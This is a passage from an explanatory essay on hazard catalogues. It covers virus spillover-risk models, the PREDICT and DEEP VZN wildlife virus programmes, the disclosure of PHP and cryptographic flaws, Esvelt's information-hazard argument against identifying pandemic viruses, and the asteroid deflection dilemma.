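| Total | 304 | 696 | 1,000 |

A flagged virus has a 2.3% chance of being dangerous, compared with 1% for a virus picked at random. The asteroid 2024 YR4 had a similar peak impact probability, 3%, but a few more weeks of observations could show astronomers whether it would hit Earth. More sequencing of the same virus would not settle whether it is dangerous, and the 2.3% figure does not indicate when any harm would occur.

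Newer models do better. Kawasaki, Suzuki and Hamada (2025), in *Hidden challenges in evaluating spillover risk of zoonotic viruses using machine learning models*, built one from a language model trained on genetic sequences, and it performed well even on partial genomes. When they trained it only on data up to 2018, it correctly classified most viruses discovered later. But it and other current models did poorly at identifying the risk from certain lineages, including the virus that causes COVID-19. Mollentze and colleagues had found that their own model would have rated that virus as relatively high risk, so success with it seems to depend on the model and how researchers test it.

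#### Filling in the missing hosts

A virus that infects many species is more likely to infect people too, so knowing its hosts would improve any ranking of viruses by their risk to people. In *Divide-and-conquer*, Wardeh, Blagrove and colleagues (2021) tried to predict undiscovered hosts. They started with 6,331 known links between 1,896 viruses and 1,436 mammal species. One set of models used the traits of the viruses, another the traits of the mammals, and a third the pattern of known links. The team accepted a new link if at least two of the three sets predicted it.

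This produced 20,832 new links, with a 90% range from 2,736 to 97,062. For West Nile virus alone, the estimated number of missing hosts ranged from 15 to 509. The sets of models agreed with one another on at least 96% of all possible pairs, but the accepted links make up less than 1% of those pairs, so models that almost always predict no link will agree nearly all the time. The most influential virus trait was how closely a mammal is related to the virus's known hosts, so gaps in the existing record carry over into the predictions.

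### A record that changes as people search

Wille and colleagues show how misleading that record can be. About 90% of the fish viruses known in 2008 caused disease in fish, but by 2020 the share had fallen below 20%. It fell because virologists had started looking at healthy fish as well as sick ones, and the number of known fish viruses had grown tenfold.

Nine in ten fish viruses known in 2008 caused disease. By 2020 the number of known fish viruses had grown tenfold, and fewer than 20% of them caused disease. The number of harmful ones had roughly doubled at most, while the number of apparently harmless ones had grown at least eightyfold. A model trained on the 2008 list would have predicted that almost any new fish virus was dangerous.

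Fish viruses don't infect people, but the record for birds has changed in a similar way. Between 2008 and 2020, the share of known bird viruses that infect people fell significantly. Bias in the asteroid catalogue does little harm to an individual forecast, because discovering other asteroids doesn't change the predicted path of Bennu. But discovering a thousand harmless viruses can change the risk score of every virus on the list.

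The modellers reply that a ranking doesn't have to predict outbreaks to be useful. Grange and colleagues present SpillOver as a way to choose which viruses to investigate first, and Mollentze and colleagues say the same of their genome model. The example above looks much better by this standard, because a laboratory with time to study 304 of the 1,000 viruses would cover seven of the ten dangerous ones by following the model, but only about three by choosing at random.

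This is a fair defence of using ranking to set priorities, provided the model performs as well on new viruses as it did in tests. But ranking doesn't give a virus catalogue the forecasting step that an asteroid catalogue has. Someone still has to find out whether a highly ranked virus is dangerous, and confirming that a virus could cause a pandemic is itself risky. The scores may also reproduce the bias in the record, which would put a dangerous virus from a neglected group of animals near the bottom of the list.

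## Sampling wildlife viruses in advance, from PREDICT to DEEP VZN

In 2009 the US government began paying scientists to look for dangerous viruses in wild animals before those viruses could infect people. Its first programme, PREDICT, found about a thousand new viruses. The second, DEEP VZN, aimed to find around ten times as many, but the government ended it before any fieldwork began.

### What PREDICT did

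The US Agency for International Development (USAID) started PREDICT after a bird flu scare, and the University of California, Davis, led it. The programme had two five-year phases and cost about $200 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration ended pandemic early-warning program to detect coronaviruses* (2020). UC Davis' *Emerging Pandemic Threats Program 2 PREDICT-2* puts the second phase at $138.4 million.

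Field teams sampled bats, rodents, monkeys and other animals in places where people have close contact with them, such as markets, farms and caves. Laboratories then tested the samples for stretches of genetic code that related viruses share. Such a test can reveal an unknown virus, as long as it covers that virus's family.

The first phase covered 28 virus families. USAID then decided it would learn more from larger samples of fewer kinds, according to *Discovery & Exploration of Emerging Pathogens* (2021), its funding notice for DEEP VZN. In the second phase, laboratories looked for influenza viruses, coronaviruses, filoviruses (the family that includes Ebola) and paramyxoviruses (which include measles and Nipah). The teams also tested people who lived or worked near the animals.

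The PREDICT Consortium's *Advancing Global Health Security at the Frontiers of Disease Emergence* (2020) lists final totals of more than 1.3 million laboratory tests and 1,173 viruses identified, 958 of them new to science. The viruses included 177 coronaviruses, of which 113 were new. The programme also strengthened 67 laboratories in 36 countries. According to PREDICT's *Pandemic Preparedness for Global Health Security*, its teams trained 6,800 people and sampled about 164,000 animals and people.

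Fieldwork stopped in September 2019, when the funding ran out, probably less than two months before SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, began to spread. Peter Daszak, whose organisation EcoHealth Alliance was one of the main partners, called the cut shortsighted. But at PREDICT's rate of just under 100 new viruses a year, two more months would have added about 16, and there is little reason to think SARS-CoV-2 would have been one of them.

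### The Global Virome Project

Dennis Carroll, who had overseen PREDICT at USAID, and Jonna Mazet, who had directed it for a decade, wanted a much larger search. With Daszak and others, they proposed the Global Virome Project, the ten-year, $1.2 billion plan to find most unknown viruses in mammals and waterfowl. National teams would follow common procedures and put their results in an open database.

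Carroll and colleagues expected the database to help doctors identify the cause of an unexplained illness sooner. Vaccine developers could also test candidates against hundreds of relatives of a known virus and choose the one that protected most broadly. With enough examples, machine learning might pick out the traits of viruses that infect people.

They compared the project to the Human Genome Project, which mapped human DNA. The comparison is flattering, because virologists have no comparably firm estimate of how many viruses exist. Geneticists knew roughly how long the human genome was, so they could tell when they had nearly finished.

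The economic argument started from an estimate that influenza pandemics cost the world an average of $570 billion a year. At $120 million a year, the project would pay for itself if it reduced those losses by about 0.02%. But if it made pandemics 0.02% more likely, the extra losses would be about as large as its budget. The case therefore depends on whether virus hunting prevents more pandemics than it causes, and both effects could be too small to measure.

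No funder has paid for the project on that scale. USAID chose a smaller successor to PREDICT instead.

### What DEEP VZN planned

Washington State University's *WSU to lead $125 million USAID project to detect emerging viruses* (2021) announced DEEP VZN (Discovery & Exploration of Emerging Pathogens – Viral Zoonoses) in October 2021. The university and its partners would spend about $125 million over five years in up to 12 countries. They planned to collect more than 800,000 samples, mostly from wildlife, and expected to find 8,000 to 12,000 new viruses. They would look only for coronaviruses, filoviruses and paramyxoviruses, since other USAID projects covered influenza.

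The plan was to follow animals along their route to people. A bat caught in a cave might pass through a rural market and a city market before it reached a restaurant. Teams would sample several of these places repeatedly and try to trace any new virus back to its source and forward to anyone it might have reached. They would then rank the viruses by apparent danger and share the results publicly so that others could develop tests, drugs and vaccines.

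In GeekWire's *Preventing the next pandemic*, Tom Kawula of Washington State University said the teams would kill viruses during collection. Laboratories would study separate viral proteins instead of live viruses. USAID also ruled out gain-of-function studies, which give a virus new or stronger abilities, and infecting animals to see whether a virus spread.

Even with these precautions, the most dangerous step could still have taken place at other institutions. USAID's notice allowed the project to help countries arrange to send high-priority viruses to maximum-security laboratories for animal experiments.

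The next table compares the cost of finding a new virus in the three programmes. The Global Virome Project figure is based on the assumption that "most" means at least half of 1.6 million viruses.

| Programme | Budget | New viruses | Cost per new virus |
|---|---|---|---|
| PREDICT | about $200 million | 958 found | about $209,000 |
| DEEP VZN | $125 million | 8,000–12,000 expected | $10,000–16,000 |
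| Global Virome Project | $1.2 billion | at least 800,000 expected | at most $1,500 |

PREDICT's figure overstates the cost of discovery alone, because the money also paid for training and for help during 53 outbreaks. Even so, both later plans relied on finding viruses far more cheaply. Finding viruses is also easier than working out whether they could cause a pandemic, a task that USAID still described, after PREDICT, as lengthy and expensive.

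### Why USAID cancelled it

Doubts about DEEP VZN's safety reached USAID within months. BMJ Group, whose journal first revealed the cancellation, reports that two White House biosecurity officials, Jason Matheny and Daniel Gastfriend, took their concerns to USAID's head, Samantha Power, in December 2021 and advised her to shut the programme down. Power eventually promised a review of whether it could manage the risks.

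Senator Jim Risch, the top Republican on the Foreign Relations Committee, had questioned the programme from the start and said in a statement on Vote Smart, "I held all funding for the program." In May 2023 the Republican leaders of a House committee asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, to assess the benefits and risks of this kind of research.

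USAID decided to end DEEP VZN in June 2023, according to GAO's *Virus Field Research* (2024). The agency told Senate aides in July, and the public found out in September. By then the project had received about 10% of its promised funding and was still waiting for approval to start fieldwork, according to Fronteras Desk's *USAID virus monitoring program gets canceled*. Donovan Smith (2023) reported in *Biden administration quashes virus research after critics raise safety concerns* that the university and its partners had spent about $7.6 million.

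Critics believed the programme could start the kind of pandemic it was supposed to prevent. Sampling brings people close to infected animals, and transporting or studying the samples can also lead to accidents. Risch doubted that USAID could make sure foreign laboratories kept dangerous viruses secure. Matheny thought the agency had probably concluded that the risks outweighed the benefits.

The researchers saw the project as a way to train local scientists and watch for disease. They acknowledged the risks but said they wanted to help laboratories do this work as safely as possible. Kawula told Donovan Smith that the project "got tangled up in some politics we couldn't control".

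Both accounts are probably partly true. The critics included officials in a Democratic White House as well as Republican senators, so the dispute was not purely partisan. But COVID-19 had made virus hunting a political liability, and USAID said the pandemic had led it to reconsider the "relative risks and impact" of its work. It told GAO that studying new viruses before they infect people no longer matched its priorities.

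DEEP VZN therefore provides no evidence about whether a large virus catalogue gives useful warning or whether the program's safety plans would have worked, so we have to look at PREDICT instead.

### Did PREDICT's list give any warning?

As far as anyone knows, none of the new viruses on PREDICT's list has since caused an outbreak in people. One expert told GAO that virus field research had never predicted which virus would spill over.

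PREDICT's list was so short that it was unlikely to give much warning. USAID names eight animal viruses that emerged in people between 1994 and 2019, or about three a decade. Even by the lowest estimate of 40,000 mammal viruses, the 958 new ones PREDICT found are about 2.4% of the total. If each new threat had a 2.4% chance of being on the list, the chance of at least one match in a decade would be about 7%. We can therefore learn little from PREDICT's lack of success about what a nearly complete catalogue could do.

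Marburg virus, a deadly relative of Ebola, comes closest to a success. In 2018 PREDICT and other teams found it in fruit bats in Sierra Leone, more than 2,400 km from the nearest previous detection. Three years later, neighbouring Guinea reported West Africa's first known human case, in a man who had already died. Scientists had known about Marburg since 1967, so the useful discovery was that it was present in West Africa. The bat finding gave doctors in the region a reason to consider Marburg, although it isn't clear that it sped up the Guinean diagnosis.

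PREDICT also discovered Bombali virus, the first ebolavirus that scientists found before it had made any known person or animal ill. Another new virus, from a bat in Uganda, was related to the virus that causes Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS). Researchers tested whether it could infect human cells and concluded that it probably posed no threat. This is similar to ruling out an asteroid impact, but the conclusion could become outdated because a virus can change.

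Some discoveries led to practical advice. The American Veterinary Medical Association (AVMA, 2020) describes how teams found in a bat the Ebola virus that caused the 2014–16 epidemic, then taught people in nearby villages how to reduce their risk. PREDICT also produced a picture book about living safely with bats. The consortium wrote that the book appeared effective, but USAID noted in 2021 that nobody had yet evaluated whether it changed what people knew or did.

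Experts told GAO that field research cannot be shown to have prevented a pandemic, because nobody can know what would have happened without it. They added that it would be unethical to warn one group about an infected animal and leave another uninformed for comparison. Researchers could still measure smaller effects, such as whether villagers handle bats less often after reading the book.

### SARS-CoV-2 as a test

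PREDICT was right to worry about coronaviruses. Its researchers found that these viruses move easily between species, and blood tests suggested that some people in rural China had already been exposed to bat coronaviruses. In 2016, other scientists reported that a bat relative of the 2002 SARS virus could probably infect people, and GAO counts that report as a successful prediction.

But these warnings covered a whole group of viruses and did not identify SARS-CoV-2 or where or when it would appear. The equivalent for asteroids would be a warning that objects on a certain kind of orbit sometimes hit the Earth.

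The closest relative of SARS-CoV-2 known at the start of the pandemic came from a bat that the Wuhan Institute of Virology had sampled in southern China in 2013. The institute had published only a short fragment of the virus's genome before 2020. The two genomes are about 96% identical, but they differ by some 1,200 letters, which reflects decades of separate evolution. Even if the full sequence had been public, nobody could have worked out from it that SARS-CoV-2 was about to emerge.

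After the pandemic began, laboratories went back to the samples PREDICT had collected in Asia. USAID reported two new SARS-related coronaviruses in nine animals. Of 3,329 people tested, 35 had antibodies to viruses of this kind. Stored samples can therefore help investigators after an outbreak, even when no one recognised their importance beforehand.

The programme's laboratories and training may have helped more than its list of viruses. Thailand used a test for the whole coronavirus family to identify SARS-CoV-2 in a traveller from Wuhan, two days before China announced the cause of the outbreak. Mazet told the Los Angeles Times that PREDICT-trained scientists had prompted early social distancing in Rwanda. Neither required SARS-CoV-2 or a close relative to have been catalogued.

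#### What earlier research contributed to vaccines

Earlier coronavirus research sped up vaccine development. Experts told GAO that work during the 2002–03 SARS outbreak had taught scientists about the spike protein, which the virus uses to enter cells. Scientists studying the MERS virus later found how to hold this protein in the right shape for a vaccine. Both viruses had already made people ill, so this research is a good argument for studying known threats in depth but a weaker one for listing thousands of unknown ones.

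The viruses PREDICT found were more directly useful for testing drugs. The consortium says other scientists used its coronaviruses to test antivirals, including the only antiviral in use against COVID-19 in late 2020. A drug that works on several related viruses has a better chance of working on the next one to emerge.

Even a catalogue entry for SARS-CoV-2 would have saved little time in designing a vaccine. Moderna and US government scientists settled on their design within days of seeing the virus's sequence in January 2020. Trials and manufacturing took most of the following year. To save those months, a developer would have had to test a vaccine before the outbreak. Experts told GAO that developers usually wait until they know a virus could make many people sick, because the work is expensive. With thousands of candidate viruses and no reliable forecast, they would not know which to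 choose.

### The risk of an accident

US agencies told GAO that they knew of no researcher who had caught a virus during fieldwork in the previous ten years. This is only mildly reassuring, because GAO found no comprehensive requirement to report such infections, and doctors can easily miss an infection with a virus that nobody has described.

In 2012, just before the period GAO examined, a wildlife biologist fell ill with a new virus, later named Sosuga, after handling bats and rodents in South Sudan and Uganda. The biologist had reportedly not always worn protective equipment. Scientists concluded that bats were probably the source but could not prove it.

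GAO found no federal law or international standard that broadly covers collecting samples from wildlife. US workplace safety standards don't apply abroad, and the special rules for dangerous pathogens apply only once someone knows that a sample contains one. With a new virus, researchers find this out only after the riskiest contact with the animal.

Defenders can reasonably reply that hunters, market traders and people who collect bat droppings for fertiliser have far more contact with these animals, usually without protection, so a few careful field teams add little. But this comparison leaves out the risks that follow contact. Researchers may carry an infection back to a large city, and laboratories concentrate on the viruses that look most dangerous. Jeyapragasan (2024), in *Risk-Benefit Assessment of Pandemic Virus Identification*, built a mathematical model to compare these risks with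 the benefits, but it relies partly on expert judgement because few accidents are on record.

The largest uncertainty is the origin of COVID-19. Most pandemics of known origin began when people caught a virus from an animal, as GAO reported in 2023, but one could also start in a laboratory. Think Global Health's *Gain of Fiction* argues that considerable evidence points to spillover at a live animal market in Wuhan. Others suspect an accident at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which studied bat coronaviruses and had received equipment through PREDICT. In June 2025 a World Health Organization advisory group leaned towards spillover but could not rule out a laboratory accident without information that China had not shared.

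The virus's origin matters a great deal for judging virus catalogues. If it spread naturally from animals, PREDICT was looking for a real danger and missed it. If it escaped during research, then collecting and studying bat viruses led to millions of deaths, far more than any virus catalogue is known to have prevented.

### From fieldwork to databases

USAID no longer exists as a separate agency. In March 2025 Congress kept global health security funding for USAID and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention at $993 million, according to KFF's *The Trump Administration’s Foreign Aid Review*. But USAID stopped running aid programmes that July, and the State Department took over those that remained.

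In May 2025 President Trump ordered an end to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China and other countries with inadequate oversight. The order also covers other biological research in those countries that could threaten public health, which might include virus collecting. In the United States, it suspended dangerous gain-of-function research that was federally funded until officials wrote a new policy. Congress was still considering the subject in January 2026, when GAO (2026) sent members a report on risky pathogen research.

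Virologists can also discover viruses by searching existing genetic data. Scientists who sequence the genetic material in a tissue or water sample often pick up viruses they were not looking for, and many put the raw data in public archives. Edgar and colleagues searched 5.7 million of these data sets by computer and in 2022 reported about 132,000 new RNA viruses, more than a hundred times as many as PREDICT found. Their search required no new fieldwork and carried no risk of infection.

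The new list is much less focused on threats to people. Many of the samples came from soil, water or mixtures of organisms, so it is often unclear what a virus infects. The method also depends on samples that other people collected, and it misses animals that nobody has sequenced. It makes compiling a longer list far cheaper and safer, but it doesn't make forecasting from the list any easier.

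## Deciding what to publish when a catalogue could help attackers

Astronomers, virologists and software engineers usually publish what they find so that others can check it and act on it, but some of those others may want to cause harm. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term *information hazard* for a risk that arises from the spread of true information.

### Who would act first

Suppose a council checks every front door in town and finds 200 broken locks. If it publishes the addresses, burglars can use the list that night, but locksmiths will need weeks to repair all the locks. If it writes to the owners first and publishes a month later, the list will help burglars little. If it publishes only the total, both burglars and owners will learn almost nothing.

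Whether to publish an entry depends on who could use it to do harm, who could use it to remove the hazard, and which of them would finish first. It also depends on what attackers could find out for themselves, because withholding an entry gives little protection if they could easily discover the same hazard.

### Software flaws

Listing flaws usually helps with software, because programmers can fix a flaw and send users the fix, called a patch. Researchers who find a flaw normally follow coordinated disclosure, in which they report it privately to the software's makers, agree on a date, and publish the details once a patch is ready. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives makers 90 days so that they cannot put off the repair indefinitely. Each flaw also gets a number in CVE, a public catalogue that began in 1999.

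Users need the public catalogue entry to know which patch to install. Keeping the entry secret after the patch is out would do little to stop attackers, because they can compare the old and new code to work out what changed.

In 2008 Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in DNS, the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Moussouris (2026) writes in *PHP2Shell* that the patches hid the flaw well enough that working it out took some skill, but a security firm accidentally published the details 13 days after the patches came out. Moussouris had helped Kaminsky bring the software makers together, and now runs a consultancy on disclosure.

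#### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security* that researchers found several worrying bugs in it in 2024 but left them unfixed because nobody could turn them into an attack. In 2026 the security firm Calif did so with the help of AI. The attack, known as PHP2Shell, could let a stranger run programs on a website's server without logging in.

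| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 August | Calif privately reported the first flaw |
| 24 August | Wiz, another security firm, sent its own report |
| 18 September | OpenAI, which had found the same underlying cause independently, reported more ways to attack |
| 17 October | First recorded attempt to use the flaws |
| 20 October | News of the flaws leaked |
| 21 October | PHP's developers released patches, a day earlier than planned |

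The first attack attempt came 67 days after the first report of the flaws and four days before the patches. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded it. The attacker could have heard about the flaws or found them independently, as OpenAI had.

The secret then came out in several places on the same day. Daubois (2026) lists an anonymous post, a leaked screenshot of the attack tool, and a security firm's public confirmation of the flaws in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*. The rumours were right about how serious the problem was but wrong about most of what website owners needed to do. They promoted one setting as the fix and left out the measure that would have helped until the patch arrived. A partial leak can therefore help attackers more than defenders.

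Chainguard, a company that distributes software, had received the patch in confidence and released it more than six hours before the agreed time. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended the decision by saying that attacks had already begun. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) gives the developers' side. According to Moussouris, the foundation called the early release a unilateral break of the agreement and said its team had found no working attack in public.

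Lorenc also showed that outsiders need very little information to find a bug. After a researcher mentioned that a PHP bug was coming, Chainguard's staff used an advanced AI model to find the same bugs that night. Moussouris argues that giving skilled people a hint amounts to disclosure.

Secrets also become harder to keep as more organisations learn them. If each has a 1% chance of leaking a flaw before the patch is ready, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with ten organisations, 40% with fifty and 87% with two hundred. Yet a patch for software as common as PHP must reach many distributors before its release, or most websites will be unable to install it promptly.

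Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports that large-scale attacks began soon after the patches came out and that many servers were running outdated versions of PHP. In November the developers fixed seven more critical flaws, one caused by an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell, according to Arghire's *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (2026).

Still, Whittaker concludes that website owners largely avoided a wave of mass break-ins. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the security industry overreacted. We can't tell from the lack of a disaster, because the rush to install patches may have prevented one. But the case does support looking for flaws. Three groups reported the same one within six weeks, so it probably wouldn't have stayed secret for long anyway.

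#### Flaws that take years to fix

Cryptography makes data practically impossible to read or forge without a secret key. In July 2026, the AI company Anthropic published new attacks on two cryptographic methods. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) identifies them as a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers and a deliberately weakened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use, so publishing them gave attackers nothing they could immediately exploit.

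Anthropic and OpenAI later found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), the companies said they had reported the weaknesses to the US government and restricted access to the findings. They did not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

An ordinary patch cannot fix these weaknesses, because the problem is in the mathematics. Users have to switch to newer methods, called post-quantum cryptography, which rely on different mathematics. The two companies had expected the switch to take several years but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. Other organisations may take longer, and switching cannot protect messages an eavesdropper has already recorded.

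The companies had to give some warning, because people don't hurry to replace a system that seems to work. But advice about what to replace also gives attackers clues about where to look for weaknesses. Outsiders also find such warnings hard to judge. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings rattled financial markets, although US officials saw no immediate and widespread threat.

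Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at MIT who won the Turing Award, argues that researchers should have time to assess a dangerous discovery and prepare a response before they reveal it (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). But she opposes slowing research, because stopping it would not stop adversaries. Nobody can confine mathematics to one country or a few companies. Cryptographers also trust a method only after many people have tried and failed to break it.

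Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, giving her a financial interest in the field. The argument is still strong for cryptography, where rivals can make the same discovery with computers alone and defenders already have a replacement. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, believes neither is true of pandemic viruses.

### Esvelt's case against identifying pandemic viruses

In December 2021, two months after USAID announced DEEP VZN, Esvelt's testimony *Pandemic virus prediction and the proliferation of accessible weapons of mass destruction* urged a House subcommittee to stop funding attempts to identify viruses that could cause pandemics. Esvelt testified again in August 2022, at a hearing the U.S. Senate published as *Revisiting Gain of Function Research* (2022). The 2021 argument has six main premises.

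1. A virus that could cause a pandemic is a weapon of mass destruction, because one release could kill more people than a nuclear bomb.
2. Thousands of people have the skills to make a copy of most viruses from published information.
3. At present they do not know which one to copy. Of the millions of viruses in nature, perhaps a few hundred could cause a pandemic, and attackers will not bother with one that would probably fail.
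4. Laboratory experiments could make a particular virus a credible choice. Esvelt compares them to nuclear tests, which convince the world that a country has a working bomb.
5. Terrorists and small hostile states could not do this research themselves. Leading scientists have spent well over $100 million looking for pandemic viruses without finding a truly credible threat.
6. Defenders would gain little from the knowledge and could not protect everyone in time, especially if someone released several viruses at once.

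Esvelt therefore opposes only certain experiments, not virus research in general or even virus collection. These experiments make up less than 1% of virology, and he wants their funding to go to early-warning systems instead.

The best-known number in the testimony is the 5,000 people with doctorates who could make a virus. Esvelt starts with the two million or so people who have earned doctorates in relevant fields over 30 years, according to OECD records. One in 20 is assumed to have the right kind of laboratory training, and one in 20 of those to be skilled enough:

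$$2{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{20} \times \frac{1}{20} = 5{,}000.$$

Only the two million comes from data. If both fractions were one in ten, the estimate would be 20,000, and if both were one in 45, it would be about 1,000. Esvelt adds that there may be a similar number of capable technicians and students. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that even well-funded weapons programmes struggled because written instructions could not replace practical experience. That suggests a lower number, although better tools may since have made the work easier.

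#### Comparing the expected harm and benefit

Esvelt doesn't estimate how likely any of these people are to attack. The simple model below shows why that matters. Its unit for both harm and benefit is natural pandemics per year, so a benefit of 0.01 means preventing the equivalent of one natural pandemic a century.

Let r be the number of natural pandemics a year and f the fraction of their harm that identifying viruses in advance would prevent. On the other side, let n be the number of capable people, a the chance per year that any one of them carries out a successful attack, and k the harm from an attack compared with that from a natural pandemic. Identification does more good than harm if

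$$r f > n\,a\,k.$$

Esvelt lists five pandemics since 1889 that each killed more than a million people, or about one every 25 years. The table uses this rate and the estimate of 5,000 people. The other values and all the ranges are illustrative guesses. Each row changes one input and keeps the others at their central values.

| Input | Central value | Range | Harm divided by benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
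| Natural pandemics (r) | 1 in 25 years | 1 in 50 to 1 in 20 years | 2.5 to 1.0 |
| Harm prevented (f) | 10% | 0.1% to 30% | 125 to 0.4 |
| Capable people (n) | 5,000 | 1,000 to 20,000 | 0.25 to 5 |
| Size of an attack (k) | 1 | 0.5 to 10 | 0.6 to 12.5 |
| Chance of attack per person per year (a) | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 to 12.5 |

At the central values, identification causes about as many pandemics a year (0.005) as it prevents (0.004). The result depends most on the chance of an attack, because its plausible range spans a factor of a thousand. A chance of 1 in 100,000 would mean a successful attack about every 20 years, while 1 in 100 million would mean one every 20,000 years.

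The record of past attacks can't narrow this range much. Even if 5,000 people had been able to attack for the past 20 years and none had, that would only suggest that each person's chance of attacking in a given year was below about 1 in 33,000. By Esvelt's account it would not show even that, because nobody has yet had a credible virus to copy.

The second factor is the fraction of harm prevented, which depends on how complete the list is. Suppose that 300 viruses could cause a pandemic, all equally likely, and that knowing about one in advance would prevent 30% of its harm. If researchers have confirmed only one, they prevent 0.1% of the total harm, and the risk is 125 times the benefit. The first few entries are the hardest to justify, because an attacker needs only one entry, while a short list will probably miss the virus that emerges next.

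Esvelt also makes the comparison using assumptions as generous as possible to identifying pandemic viruses. There are no accidents, and identification prevents every natural pandemic, but it also gives thousands of people the power to release dozens of pandemic viruses. In the model, with 5,000 such people and attacks 24 times as harmful as a natural pandemic, identification is worthwhile only if the chance of an attack is below 1 in 3 million per person per year. Nobody knows whether the actual chance is that low.

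#### Replies to the argument

Defenders of virus hunting can point out that most of the viruses researchers find are never shown to be dangerous. Even most of the viruses that a risk model flags are harmless, as in the earlier example, so an attacker who chose one would usually fail. This is a good reason to worry less about lists of sequences, but it doesn't answer Esvelt's objection to the experiments. The same reasoning also implies that a catalogue becomes more useful to attackers as its forecasts improve.

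Another reply is that scientists have already published a great deal about known pathogens, so describing one more would make little difference. Esvelt answers that people have immunity to viruses already circulating among them, whereas a new one could spread freely. As far as Esvelt knows, nobody has a credible pandemic weapon today. If someone does have one, the model overstates the harm, because it should count only attacks that would not otherwise have happened.

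A catalogue would most plausibly help by speeding up vaccines. Designing a vaccine takes only days, so advance knowledge would save time only if developers also tested vaccines in people before an outbreak. Esvelt points out that to find out whether those vaccines worked, researchers would have to deliberately infect volunteers with viruses that might never have reached humans. His argument is convincing for vaccines against a single virus. A vaccine that protects against a whole virus family could be worth preparing, but developers can begin with family members already known to infect people.

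Someone else might do the experiments anyway. Esvelt thinks that powerful countries have little reason to, since a pandemic would kill their own people too. That may be too optimistic. The Soviet Union secretly developed contagious diseases as weapons even after signing the treaty banning them. But Esvelt adds that even a temporary delay would be useful, because it would give governments time to prepare defences.

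#### Safeguards short of a ban

Some safeguards would let research continue while making misuse harder. In *Biosecurity in an age of open science* (2022), James Smith and Jonas Sandbrink recommend requiring researchers to apply for access to the riskiest data. Scientists could also let others send queries to a computer tool without releasing its code.

They want safety reviews to begin before the research does. Many scientists now post papers online before a journal has reviewed them, so an editor may see a dangerous result only after it is public. Some researchers already register their plans in advance to make their results more trustworthy, and reviewers could also check those plans for possible misuse.

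Governments can also prepare defences that work without anyone identifying new viruses or knowing which one is coming. Hear This Idea's *Kevin Esvelt and Jonas Sandbrink on Risks from Biological Research* discusses several, including better protective equipment and ultraviolet light that kills germs. In the model, such defences reduce the harm from both natural pandemics and attacks.

### Asteroids and the deflection dilemma

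An asteroid's orbit is almost useless to an attacker, because nobody can yet steer an asteroid into a target. Publishing it helps defenders a great deal. Many observatories could contribute to the forecast for the asteroid 2024 YR4 because they all knew where to look. The main drawback of publishing is public alarm over asteroids that turn out to be harmless.

That could change if people learned to move asteroids easily. In 1994 the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned that any system able to push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. *The Deflection Dilemma*, which they wrote that year with Alan Harris and Gregory Canavan, argued that large impacts are so rare that misuse of the system might be more likely than the disaster it was meant to prevent. They favoured continuing to look for asteroids but waiting to build a deflection system until an asteroid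 needed to be deflected.

How serious this is depends on how far the system can move an asteroid. Imagine a flat target facing the incoming asteroid, with the Earth as a disc of radius R in the middle. A push along the orbit moves the asteroid across the target in one direction or its opposite. If the system can shift it by up to d Earth radii, the near misses that an attacker could turn into hits lie in two strips beside the disc, with a combined area of 4dR². The disc's own area is πR², so

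$$\frac{\text{misses an attacker could use}}{\text{natural hits}} = \frac{4d}{\pi} \approx 1.3\,d.$$

The table shows the average time an attacker would have to wait for a suitable asteroid of at least 140 metres, based on the earlier rate of one impact in 11,000 years.

| Push ten years before arrival | Shift in Earth radii | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.26 cm/s, as in the DART test | 0.4 | 22,000 years |
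| 6.7 cm/s | 10 | 870 years |
| 67 cm/s | 100 | 87 years |

This rough estimate leaves out close encounters with planets, which could magnify a small push. But it suggests that a modest deflection system creates little opportunity for misuse, while one strong enough to move asteroids by a hundred Earth radii would be a more serious concern. Smaller asteroids would offer more opportunities but do less damage.

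An attacker would also have to wait years for the asteroid to arrive. Meanwhile, astronomers could notice the changed orbit, and another country might be able to push the asteroid away. Any government capable of such an attack could probably build missiles that arrive within an hour. The case for limiting the most powerful deflection systems is therefore stronger than the case for hiding the catalogue, since astronomers need the catalogue to notice that someone has moved an asteroid.

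### The choices open to a cataloguer

The keeper of a list can publish everything, delay publication, restrict access, publish only summaries, or decide not to search for hazards. Publishing everything is best when attackers can't use the entries, or when defenders can act on them faster than attackers can. It also lets outsiders find mistakes that may remain in a secret list for years.

Delaying publication makes sense when a repair is being prepared. The delay needs a deadline and a plan for publishing early if the information leaks or attacks begin. PHP's developers moved their release forward by a day, before distributors had finished preparing their versions. If no repair is coming, delay only postpones the decision, though that can still help if someone is building defences in the meantime.

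Restricted access suits information that a few identifiable people need, such as the engineers writing a patch. It works less well when thousands of people have to act on the information. The catalogue's keepers must also decide whom to trust, and the people they turn away cannot check it. Registries of AI models face a related problem, because developers may want to keep some of what they report confidential.

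A summary can often give the public what it needs. Doctors in West Africa could use the news that local bats carried Marburg virus even without its genome. People who learn that bats in a certain region carry coronaviruses can decide to avoid them, and an attacker can't learn from the same report which virus to copy. Summaries are less useful to a laboratory that wants to develop a test, so the catalogue's keeper might also offer restricted access to the details.

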